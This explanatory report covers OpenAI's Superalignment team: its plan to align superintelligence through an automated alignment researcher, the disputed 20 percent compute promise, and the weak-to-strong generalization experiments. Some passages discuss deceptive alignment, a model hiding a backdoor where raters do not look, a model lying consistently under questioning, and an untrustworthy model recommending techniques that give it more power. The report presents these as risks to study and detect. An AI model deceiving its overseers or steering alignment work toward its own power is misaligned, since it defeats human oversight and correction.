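# OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departures of its alignment researchers in 2024

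## What was the Superalignment team, and how did it plan to align superintelligence?

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team from July 2023 until OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. The team studied how people could keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, and aimed to find a way within four years. No system in 2023 was close to superintelligent, but OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive before 2030.

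### Why human feedback stops working

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the team's main experiment, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code for a user. A person reading the code could not reliably tell whether it does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Researchers call such a model superhuman, meaning that it is better than people at the task, so people can no longer reliably check its work.

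In 2023 developers aligned their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs that kind of checking. Human raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. They then train the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Leike had helped develop RLHF, and its success surprised him. He recalled in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that people preferred OpenAI's first RLHF models to a model a hundred times larger that was trained without it.

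But the raters have to be able to tell good work from bad. Leike used code as an example when he explained the problem to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A model trained on human ratings might learn to avoid all bugs or only the bugs that humans find, and the training data fits both equally well. Worse, the ratings show what the raters overlook, so a model with bad aims could use them to hide a backdoor where nobody looks.

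### The announcement and the people

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that nobody had a way to steer it. They promised the effort a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Their stated goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027.

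In a footnote, they said that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. This is an unusual standard for a company to set itself, because outsiders decide whether the company has met it. If the team fell short of very high confidence, they hoped its findings would at least help others to plan. Leike wanted this standard because he worried less about an obviously misaligned system, which nobody would release, than about one that was probably fine. He told Filan that a few experts might still be uneasy about such a system while every week of delay lost a great deal of money. If the team missed its goal, he said, it would have to tell the public.

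Leike described the four-year timeline to Wiblin as a middle ground, ambitious but still within reach. It was not based on a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. He gave Filan a rough timetable. After two years, the team would want to know which techniques it would use, with mostly engineering left to do. After three, it would want its main tool, an AI system that does alignment research, to be nearly finished. If models were still too weak for that by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

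Most of the Superalignment team's staff came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team. Half of that team did "practical alignment", which dealt with the company's current models, and the other half did "scalable alignment", which dealt with future problems. After ChatGPT became a large product, the practical work moved to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. The scalable half became the Superalignment team. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*. The new team was therefore only ever part of OpenAI's safety staff, and TIME later called it the most ambitious of the company's three safety teams.

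In July 2023, Leike said the team had "about 20-ish" people. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely to pass a hundred in the whole four years. In a launch thread on Twitter, OpenAI named eight people joining the members of the old alignment team: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Adrien Ecoffet, Harri Edwards, Pavel Izmailov and Nat McAleese. Burns led the work on generalization, or how models behave in cases their training did not cover. This subgroup's December 2023 paper also lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Manas Joglekar and Jeff Wu.

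### The plan, step by step

Leike wanted to start with an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human researcher. People would align that system, and it would take over the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. He did not expect his team to solve that problem directly. "Maybe this problem isn't even solvable by humans who live today," he told Wiblin. Before the team existed, training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the three pillars of OpenAI's approach, along with training with human feedback and training AI to assist human evaluation.

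Leike pictured automating the research task by task, and thought output might rise a hundredfold or more once models handled 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. Some of those tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as coding experiments and reading the results, and he expected the rest of the industry to automate these anyway. The team meant to make a difference on the tasks that require judgment about what to try next in alignment research, where experts disagree over the basics.

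Leike said the team's job was to make a capable model trustworthy enough to use, not to build one, because capable models would come regardless. An untrustworthy model could recommend alignment techniques that look sound to people but give more power to itself or to a later model. Wiblin suspected that many readers of the announcement thought OpenAI was setting out to build a brilliant machine learning researcher.

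The automated researcher did not have to be as capable as possible. It could do small, self-contained jobs, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and software could link the jobs together, so that no model would need long-run goals of its own. This would sacrifice some capability, a loss the field calls an alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot can accept little of that loss, but a research assistant inside OpenAI had no market to compete in. Filan was not sure this would work, because deciding what to do next seems to require understanding the whole project. Leike answered that the team could put the larger goal into the model's instructions and have people rate each suggestion when it was made, without waiting years to see how it turned out.

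To train the automated researcher, the team needed a training signal for work that people struggle to judge. It looked first to scalable oversight, a group of methods in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI. These methods rely on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, a programmer may never find a bug in a long file alone, but can confirm it quickly once an AI model points to the line. In recursive reward modeling, people train an assistant on the easier task of evaluation, use it to supervise a system on a harder task, and then repeat the process with still harder tasks.

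Filan raised what is probably the most serious worry about this. If people cannot tell good critiques from plausible ones, the process may settle on critiques that merely sound good, and each round would then make the error harder to see. Leike agreed that this was one of the key questions and proposed a way to measure the problem. Researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, show people either the original or the flawed version at random, and count how often they notice the flaw with and without help.

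Researchers can also train one copy of a model to sort sound work from flawed work, and ask another copy to write critiques. If the first copy catches flaws that the critiques leave out, the model holds information that its overseers are not getting. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. Measuring it depends on having examples that really are flawed, and when Filan pressed him on this, Leike conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for them.

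Oversight cannot cover everything a model does, so the team wanted to understand how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise to tasks they cannot. Leike had originally hoped to avoid relying on this generalization, because researchers poorly understand how neural networks generalize. Sutskever kept raising the subject, which led to the experiments in which a small model supervises a large one.

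Next the team had to check whether the training had worked, using tools it had not used in training, because a model trained on its own test will pass it whether or not it is aligned. The announcement named two kinds of check: automated searches for bad behavior and for bad internals. The second is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Leike thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but he considered it crazy not to try, because researchers can read and alter every value in an artificial network. He also hoped to train one model through scalable oversight and another through generalization, and have them check each other's answers.

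To test its checks, the team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the checks caught them. Leike wanted to learn how hard it is for a model to lie so consistently that questioning never exposes it, and the only way to find out was to try to train such a model. This risked producing what the team was trying to prevent, so he proposed harmless goals, such as secretly trying to get a person to say a certain catchphrase or to run a command that does nothing. He compared it to hiring a burglar who only has to break into a building and shake your hand.

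Once an automated researcher had passed these tests, OpenAI would use large amounts of compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, to run many copies of it. The copies would work out how to align the next, somewhat smarter generation, which would align the one after. Leike did not expect the final method to resemble anything his team was doing. He hoped it might include mathematical guarantees, but said he didn't know what it would look like and didn't think anyone did.

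At every handover, people would have to be confident that the new model was aligned well enough to do the next round of research. There is still little evidence for this part of such plans. According to Reed's (2026) summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI in 2018, argued that AI companies' plans might work but lacked compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI passed human level.

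### Older ideas behind the plan

Much of this had existed for years as theory. Burns and colleagues complained that earlier work either studied superhuman models through theoretical frameworks and toy problems, or ran experiments on current models that did not address the difficulties specific to superhuman ones. The team wanted to study those difficulties experimentally.

Capability amplification is Paul Christiano's idea that a person with several copies of an AI assistant can answer harder questions than the assistant can alone. The person breaks a question into pieces for the copies to answer. The assistant then learns from the combined answers and improves, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The assistant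 learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. But a hard-coded program took the person's place, so the experiment didn't test whether people can break real problems into pieces this way.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. In theory, though, an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules that avoid this problem. Researchers were still studying debate in September 2026, when a collaboration with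 the Australian AI Safety Institute produced *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge is the problem of getting a superhuman model to report what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. Burns and colleagues trace it to a 2022 work by Christiano and others. Deceptive alignment, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), describes a model whose goal differs from the one it was trained for, but which has enough information about its training to look better aligned than it is. The deliberately misaligned models were a way to study deceptive alignment in the laboratory.

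In an appendix, Burns and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their version of the plan. The first was that models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from huge amounts of text, would not be deceptively aligned. They also assumed that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman, and that progress would be gradual enough to leave time to use them. They did not claim that any of this was true by default. A few months earlier, Leike had told Filan that a fast takeoff, with AI systems improving very quickly, was "reasonably likely". He thought automated researchers would be a good way to keep up if it happened, but this would work only if they were ready and trustworthy before it began.

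He was still optimistic. He put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85 percent, up from about 60 the year before, while traders on a play-money prediction market gave the team a 15 percent chance of doing it within four years. One of his reasons was that researchers could now measure progress and improve on it step by step, but he said this would probably get them only as far as the automated researcher, not to superintelligence.

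## How much compute was the team promised, and how much did it get?

The Superalignment team's plan required a lot of compute. Leike told Filan that AI researchers would be much easier to recruit than human ones, because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train and run AI models. If AI systems end up doing most research, a company's decisions about who gets its chips will in effect also decide who gets its researchers.

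In posts that AIwire collected, Leike called the promised fifth of compute the largest investment in alignment ever made and "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far". But it is hard to say how much compute OpenAI had promised.

### What the wording leaves open

Leike and Sutskever stated the promise twice in OpenAI's announcement. Right after introducing the new team, they wrote that the company was dedicating a fifth of its compute "to this effort". Later, they wrote more fully that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. They called the team the company's "chief basic research bet", but said they expected many teams to contribute.

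The words "secured to date" seem to fix the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought later. The Decoder, a technology news site, read it this way, describing the pledge as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a share that grows with the company. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. The word "secured" is also unclear, since it might cover only chips already running or also chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

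"Over the next four years" gives an end date but no schedule, so OpenAI could have spread the compute evenly or held most of it back until 2027. The size of the promise also depends on whether the company meant machines or a total quantity of processing, because a team given a fifth of the machines could use them again every year, while a fixed quantity of processing would have to last all four years.

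It was also unclear whether the compute was promised to the team or to work on aligning superintelligence in general. Leike gave Filan both versions in a single sentence, saying the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". The difference may have seemed unimportant in July 2023, because the team was the main group working on that problem, but it mattered once OpenAI had dissolved the team.

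### An illustration

To see how much the four readings differ, suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the year from July 2023 and its compute tripled every year after that. The table gives the units that would go to alignment each year under each reading, with their share of the company's compute in brackets.

| Year from July | OpenAI's total | 20 units, spread evenly | 20 units, mostly in the last year | 20 units every year | 20% of each year's total |
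|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| Four years | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

Alignment research gets forty times as much compute under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous ones. The most generous reading fits badly with the phrase "secured to date", but it is probably what many people understood by "20 percent of OpenAI's compute".

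A company growing this fast also has a reason to wait, because all 20 units would be a fifth of its compute in the first year but only 0.7 percent in the fourth.

OpenAI could have delivered the compute late in good faith, because the team's own plan needed most of it in the last year, once OpenAI could run many copies of the automated alignment researcher. A team of about 20 people also may not have been able to use a fifth of the company's compute in its first year. But if AI systems were doing much of the research by the fourth year, 17 units out of 2,700 would leave alignment with a very small share of that research.

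### What the team received

The most detailed account of the team's compute came out in Fortune on May 21, 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, relied on about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That baseline was fixed, so the company's later growth doesn't explain the gap.

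According to these sources, the team never received the promised fifth as its own allocation. It got far less, through the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The sources said executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

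The refusals matter because, according to the same sources, the team's total budget was far below the promised level when executives turned down its requests. Otherwise they would prove little, since any research team may ask for more chips than its company can spare. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn did not report which ideas, so it is hard to judge what research was lost.

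One unnamed source also said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. This account rests on that one person, but the published wording allows all three readings.

That also makes it harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for a little over ten months of the promised four years. If OpenAI owed it 5 percent a year, a budget far below 20 percent might still have been on schedule, and if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, almost none of it was overdue. Kahn reported no figure for what the team received, so we can't tell from his account whether it got even 5 percent.

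The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the company soon rehired. Sutskever had voted for the firing and, according to people familiar with the team, played no part in directing the team after that month. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

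The team may well have been short of compute from the start and even shorter after November. If it was short from the start, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while its chief scientist was there to defend it, and the board crisis explains only part of the problem. Quarterly figures would settle the question, but Kahn did not publish any.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or equity they had already earned, since a non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company. But readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked on the team or seen its budget, and Kahn cited no internal documents.

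Leike is the main named source supporting this account. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He co-led the team and would have known, though he gave no number either. Another press report from that week, reposted by OODA Loop, quoted a person from the team who said OpenAI had often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. This person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the report may not be independent confirmation.

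### How OpenAI later described the promise

In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate letter, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research did receive.

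The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but they changed the promise in their question. They left out "secured to date", which made it sound like a share of all OpenAI's compute, and they wrote "AI safety" where Leike and Sutskever had written about superintelligence alignment, a much narrower subject. They asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving one.

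Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarized his answer as a pledge to keep allocating 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon wrote, more carefully, that in July 2023 OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured", so the amount was still fixed. He also wrote that the company had always meant this for safety efforts across OpenAI, not just for one team. Altman repeated this on X.

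The wording of the promise supports Kwon's point about the team. Leike and Sutskever had written that many teams would contribute, and the longer version of their promise commits the compute to solving a problem without reserving it for one team. OpenAI could therefore have spent some of the compute outside the team and still kept its promise.

His other change, from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, is much harder to defend. The 2023 announcement treated the two separately, describing the new team's work as "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. If the compute used by the much larger staff aligning current models counted toward the 20 percent, OpenAI might have met much of the promise without giving any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

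Kwon also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. In his answer on compute, he did not deny that the company had refused the team's requests, and he did not say how much compute any team had received.

OpenAI still had a version of the promise on its website in 2026, almost two years after it dissolved the team. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents, captured an OpenAI safety page on May 12, 2026, in a record titled *Superalignment Research Commitment*. On that page, OpenAI said it had set up a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. The wording has no reference to 2023 and no time limit, so read literally it is the largest version of the promise. It may be old text that nobody removed, since the capture doesn't show when OpenAI wrote it. ConductAtlas noted that OpenAI did not explain on the page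 how or over what period it measures the compute, or how anyone could verify it.

That same month, Sutskever testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to a press account, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. We can't infer from this remark how much compute the team got.

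The promised 20 percent is easy to confuse with a separate figure that OpenAI published in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimates that monitoring OpenAI's models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it. Classifiers check every piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute.

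This is an ongoing part of using powerful models and has no connection to the 2023 research budget. But under Kwon's broad description, "safety efforts" could conceivably include it. OpenAI could then report a large amount of safety compute while using very little of it to research how to align superintelligence.

### What a checkable promise would need

There is good evidence that the team was short of compute, because Leike said so under his own name and OpenAI did not dispute it in its answer to the senators. The claim that the team never came close to getting a fifth is also credible, but that claim and the details of who refused what come from unnamed people. OpenAI broke its promise if the team was supposed to have a fifth of the 2023 compute from the beginning and Kahn's sources are right. If the compute was for several teams and not due until 2027, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI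 broke its promise.

OpenAI could have made its compute promise to the Superalignment team possible to check. It needed to state the amount in advance in a unit that people can count, such as hours of use on a particular kind of chip, and say whether that included chips on order. A percentage also works if the company publishes the total and the date it refers to. OpenAI may not want competitors to know how many chips it has, but it could show the figures to an outside auditor and publish only whether it had met the target.

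A schedule matters just as much. In the illustration above, OpenAI could have promised five units every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, with unused units carried over. The team could then have planned its experiments around a known amount of compute, and a shortfall would have been visible by the autumn of 2023. The team could also have saved units while it was too small to use its full share, then used them toward the end, when its plan needed more compute.

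OpenAI would also have had to say which work counted toward the compute promise. The 2023 announcement provided most of a workable rule by separating superintelligence alignment from the safety of current products. Methods that serve both purposes, such as using AI to help people check a model's answers, are harder to classify, and someone other than the executives who allocate the chips should probably decide those cases.

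The promise also needed a rule for what would happen to the compute if the team closed. OpenAI could have said that the rest would go to other researchers working on the same problem, inside or outside the company. There was no such rule, so when the company closed the team and reassigned its remaining members (about 25 people, according to Kahn), more than three years of the promise were left with no named recipient.

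## How does the weak-to-strong experiment work, and what did it find?

The Superalignment team published its first paper on December 14, 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the team. In it, Burns and colleagues asked what happens when a supervisor trains a model more capable than the supervisor. No superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so they tested this by having a small language model supervise a large one.

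The large model could learn to copy the small one, including its mistakes, since the training rewards this. It could also end up performing better than the small model, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization.

The large model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor only needs to show it which task to do. Suppose someone with school French sorts a stack of French letters into complaints and compliments and gets a quarter of them wrong. A native speaker who looked through the two piles would soon see how they were meant to be sorted, and could then sort them more accurately.

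If this worked reliably, people could train a superhuman model on their own flawed judgments, and the model would still be good at telling whether a statement is true, whether code has a security vulnerability, or whether an answer follows instructions. The team hoped to turn such a model into a reward model or safety classifier to align the automated alignment researcher.

### The three training runs

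All the language models in the experiment came from the GPT-4 family. They had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, but most were much smaller. The largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model in the paper is a small member of this family, roughly comparable to the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. The experiment did not use the original GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Its largest model is several generations behind the models of 2026.

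These were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. The researchers finetuned them, or trained them further on a narrower task, using questions paired with answers, called labels.

For each task, the researchers first made a weak supervisor by finetuning a small model on half of a set of correctly labeled questions. This model then answered the questions in the other half, and its answers, some of them wrong, became the weak labels. They kept related language questions, such as several about the same passage, in the same half, so the supervisor never labeled a question closely related to one it had trained on.

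Then they finetuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels. It got no correct labels at all.

Finally, they finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with error-free supervision.

They tested all three models on new questions and combined the scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

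PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 percent of the test questions correctly, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

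A small experiment with images shows how PGR can differ from accuracy. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly named the object in 56.6 percent of the test photographs. The researchers used its labels to train simple classifiers on top of two newer vision models. One student reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of about 58 percent. The other reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of about 42 percent. The second student was more accurate but fell further short of its ceiling.

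PGR therefore measures how much of a model's ability the supervision brings out, so a model with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In the invented example, the student gets one question in four wrong, while the same model with good supervision would get one in ten wrong. PGR also becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. If they are two points apart, a measurement error of half a point in the student's score changes PGR by 25 percentage points.

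Nobody could calculate PGR for a real superhuman model on a task that people can't judge, because there would be no correct labels for the ceiling or the test. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to measure their results and to check their methods many times along the way. These repeated checks made it easier to end up with methods that happened to suit the test questions. As a safeguard, they developed the methods without GPT-4 itself or about half of the language tasks.

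### The tasks

The researchers chose three kinds of task. The first was a collection of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, science and the sentiment of tweets. They turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For a multiple-choice question, for instance, they paired the question with one option at a time, and the model had to judge whether that option was correct. They balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing would score 50 percent.

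The second was chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The model received the moves of a game as text and had to write the best next move. Unlike the yes-or-no tasks, this one had a huge number of possible answers. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student.

The third task was reward modeling, or predicting which of two replies a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT. The "correct" label was the rater's choice, so the ceiling was an ordinary reward model trained on those choices. The researchers did not go on to train an assistant with the reward model.

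### Results without any special method

Burns and colleagues began with naive finetuning, in which the student trains on the weak supervisor's labels as if they were correct. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size. The researchers had not assumed they would, since the students were trained only to reproduce their supervisors' answers. How much better the students did depended heavily on the task.

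The students did best on the language tasks. Even when trained on labels from the weakest supervisors, students with many orders of magnitude more compute recovered over 20 percent of the performance gap. The share recovered rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50 percent for the largest students. The increase with student size is more encouraging for alignment, because it means that larger students got more out of the same flawed labels.

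In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks.

In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before finetuning, and PGR does not show this. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already solve some puzzles without finetuning. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 percent of the puzzles, the large model solves 50 percent before finetuning and 40 percent after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is 80 percent. PGR is then 33 percent, although the weak supervision has made the model worse.

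On reward modeling, PGR was usually around 10 percent, and it almost never passed 20 percent even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. The student therefore judged replies only slightly better than its supervisor did. This is probably the paper's most important result, because companies use reward modeling, unlike the other two tasks, to help align their products. Burns and colleagues could not yet explain why the language and reward modeling results differed.

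### How students pick up their supervisors' mistakes

Students fall short of the ceiling partly because they learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. With unlimited training data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would answer exactly as its supervisor does, and PGR would be zero. The researchers had limited data and trained only briefly, so the student learned only some of the mistakes.

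They could see this happen during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its score on the correct test labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data). When the two were close in size, the score usually kept rising.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of decline overfitting. It normally happens when a model sees the same examples repeatedly and starts to memorize them. In the first epoch the student has not seen any example twice, so it can't be memorizing them in this way. It is learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, and these patterns carry over to new questions.

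One remedy is to stop training at the peak. The researchers tried this by checking the student against the correct labels and keeping the best-scoring version. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point using only weak labels.

But this is not a valid method, because it uses the correct labels to decide when to stop. Nobody would have those labels for a superhuman model, and anyone who did could just train on them. Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" and use it to estimate how much a legitimate stopping rule might improve results. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they listed "optimal early stopping" among the approaches that showed "signs of life", but did not explain there that it depends on correct labels.

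They also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. After naive finetuning, their rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75. At most 60 of those 75 shared answers can be right, so the student has repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes.

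Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did, although a larger model has more capacity to learn them. This surprised the researchers and improved their results, but it may not hold for superhuman models, which will probably be very good at imitating people.

### The confidence loss

The most successful method rewards the student for sticking to its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. It changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to make as small as possible. Burns and colleagues call the addition an auxiliary confidence loss and write the whole penalty as:

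L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the weak label, also a probability. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction turned into a definite answer, 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts relative to the supervisor's.

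Because of how cross-entropy works, this is the same as training the student toward a single mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's definite answer

Suppose the supervisor's weak label is 0.3, which leans toward no. The student's prediction is above the threshold, so its definite answer is 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Naive finetuning would have trained the student toward 0.3, but this target trains it toward a confident yes. The table gives the targets for two weak labels at the same weight.

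| Weak label | Student's prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above the threshold | 0.825 |
| 0.3 | below the threshold | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | above the threshold | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | below the threshold | 0.225 |

At this weight, the target always favors the student's answer when it disagrees with the supervisor's. The researchers raised α steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At the beginning the student learns only from the supervisor, which presumably lets it learn the task before its own answers count. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student that leans toward yes, the target passes 0.5 once α reaches about 0.29.

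They also reset the threshold for every batch of training questions so that exactly half of the student's predictions fell above it. This works because they had balanced the datasets, so about half of the correct answers were yes. It should also keep the student from drifting toward the same answer for every question and reinforcing that drift with its own predictions. The adjustment made little difference in most cases, but a large one in a few.

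With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, and the student came close to the ceiling on many of the datasets. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The student also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in size was large, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 without the confidence loss. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the weak labels it had trained on.

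The confidence loss strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it should help only if those predictions are better than the supervisor's labels. The results fit this, since the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also helped little, or did some harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

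The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. It is also hard to use for chess or writing, because the balancing step is practical only when there are a few possible answers and the researchers know roughly how common each should be. A superhuman model's most important work, such as long pieces of code or research plans, does not meet these conditions, although people could still ask a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the code is safe to run.

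The method may also have succeeded on language tasks partly because this knowledge was easy to get out of the largest models. On seven of the tasks, the researchers tried prompting the models with a few solved examples instead of finetuning them. With five correctly labeled examples, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after finetuning on correct labels. With weak labels in the examples, they matched or beat naive finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better. A reward model for superhuman work may have to bring out knowledge that is much harder to reach.

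### Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, the idea behind the handovers in the team's plan, on a small scale. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. They used two intermediate models, so the supervision passed through three steps instead of one.

In chess, students trained with naive finetuning stopped improving as the gap between them and their supervisors widened. With bootstrapping, scores kept rising with student size, and the largest students gained the most.

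In early tests, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. It plausibly helped more in chess because PGR there was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so several small steps could recover more than one large step. On the other tasks, PGR did not fall as the gap grew, so there was little to gain from dividing it.

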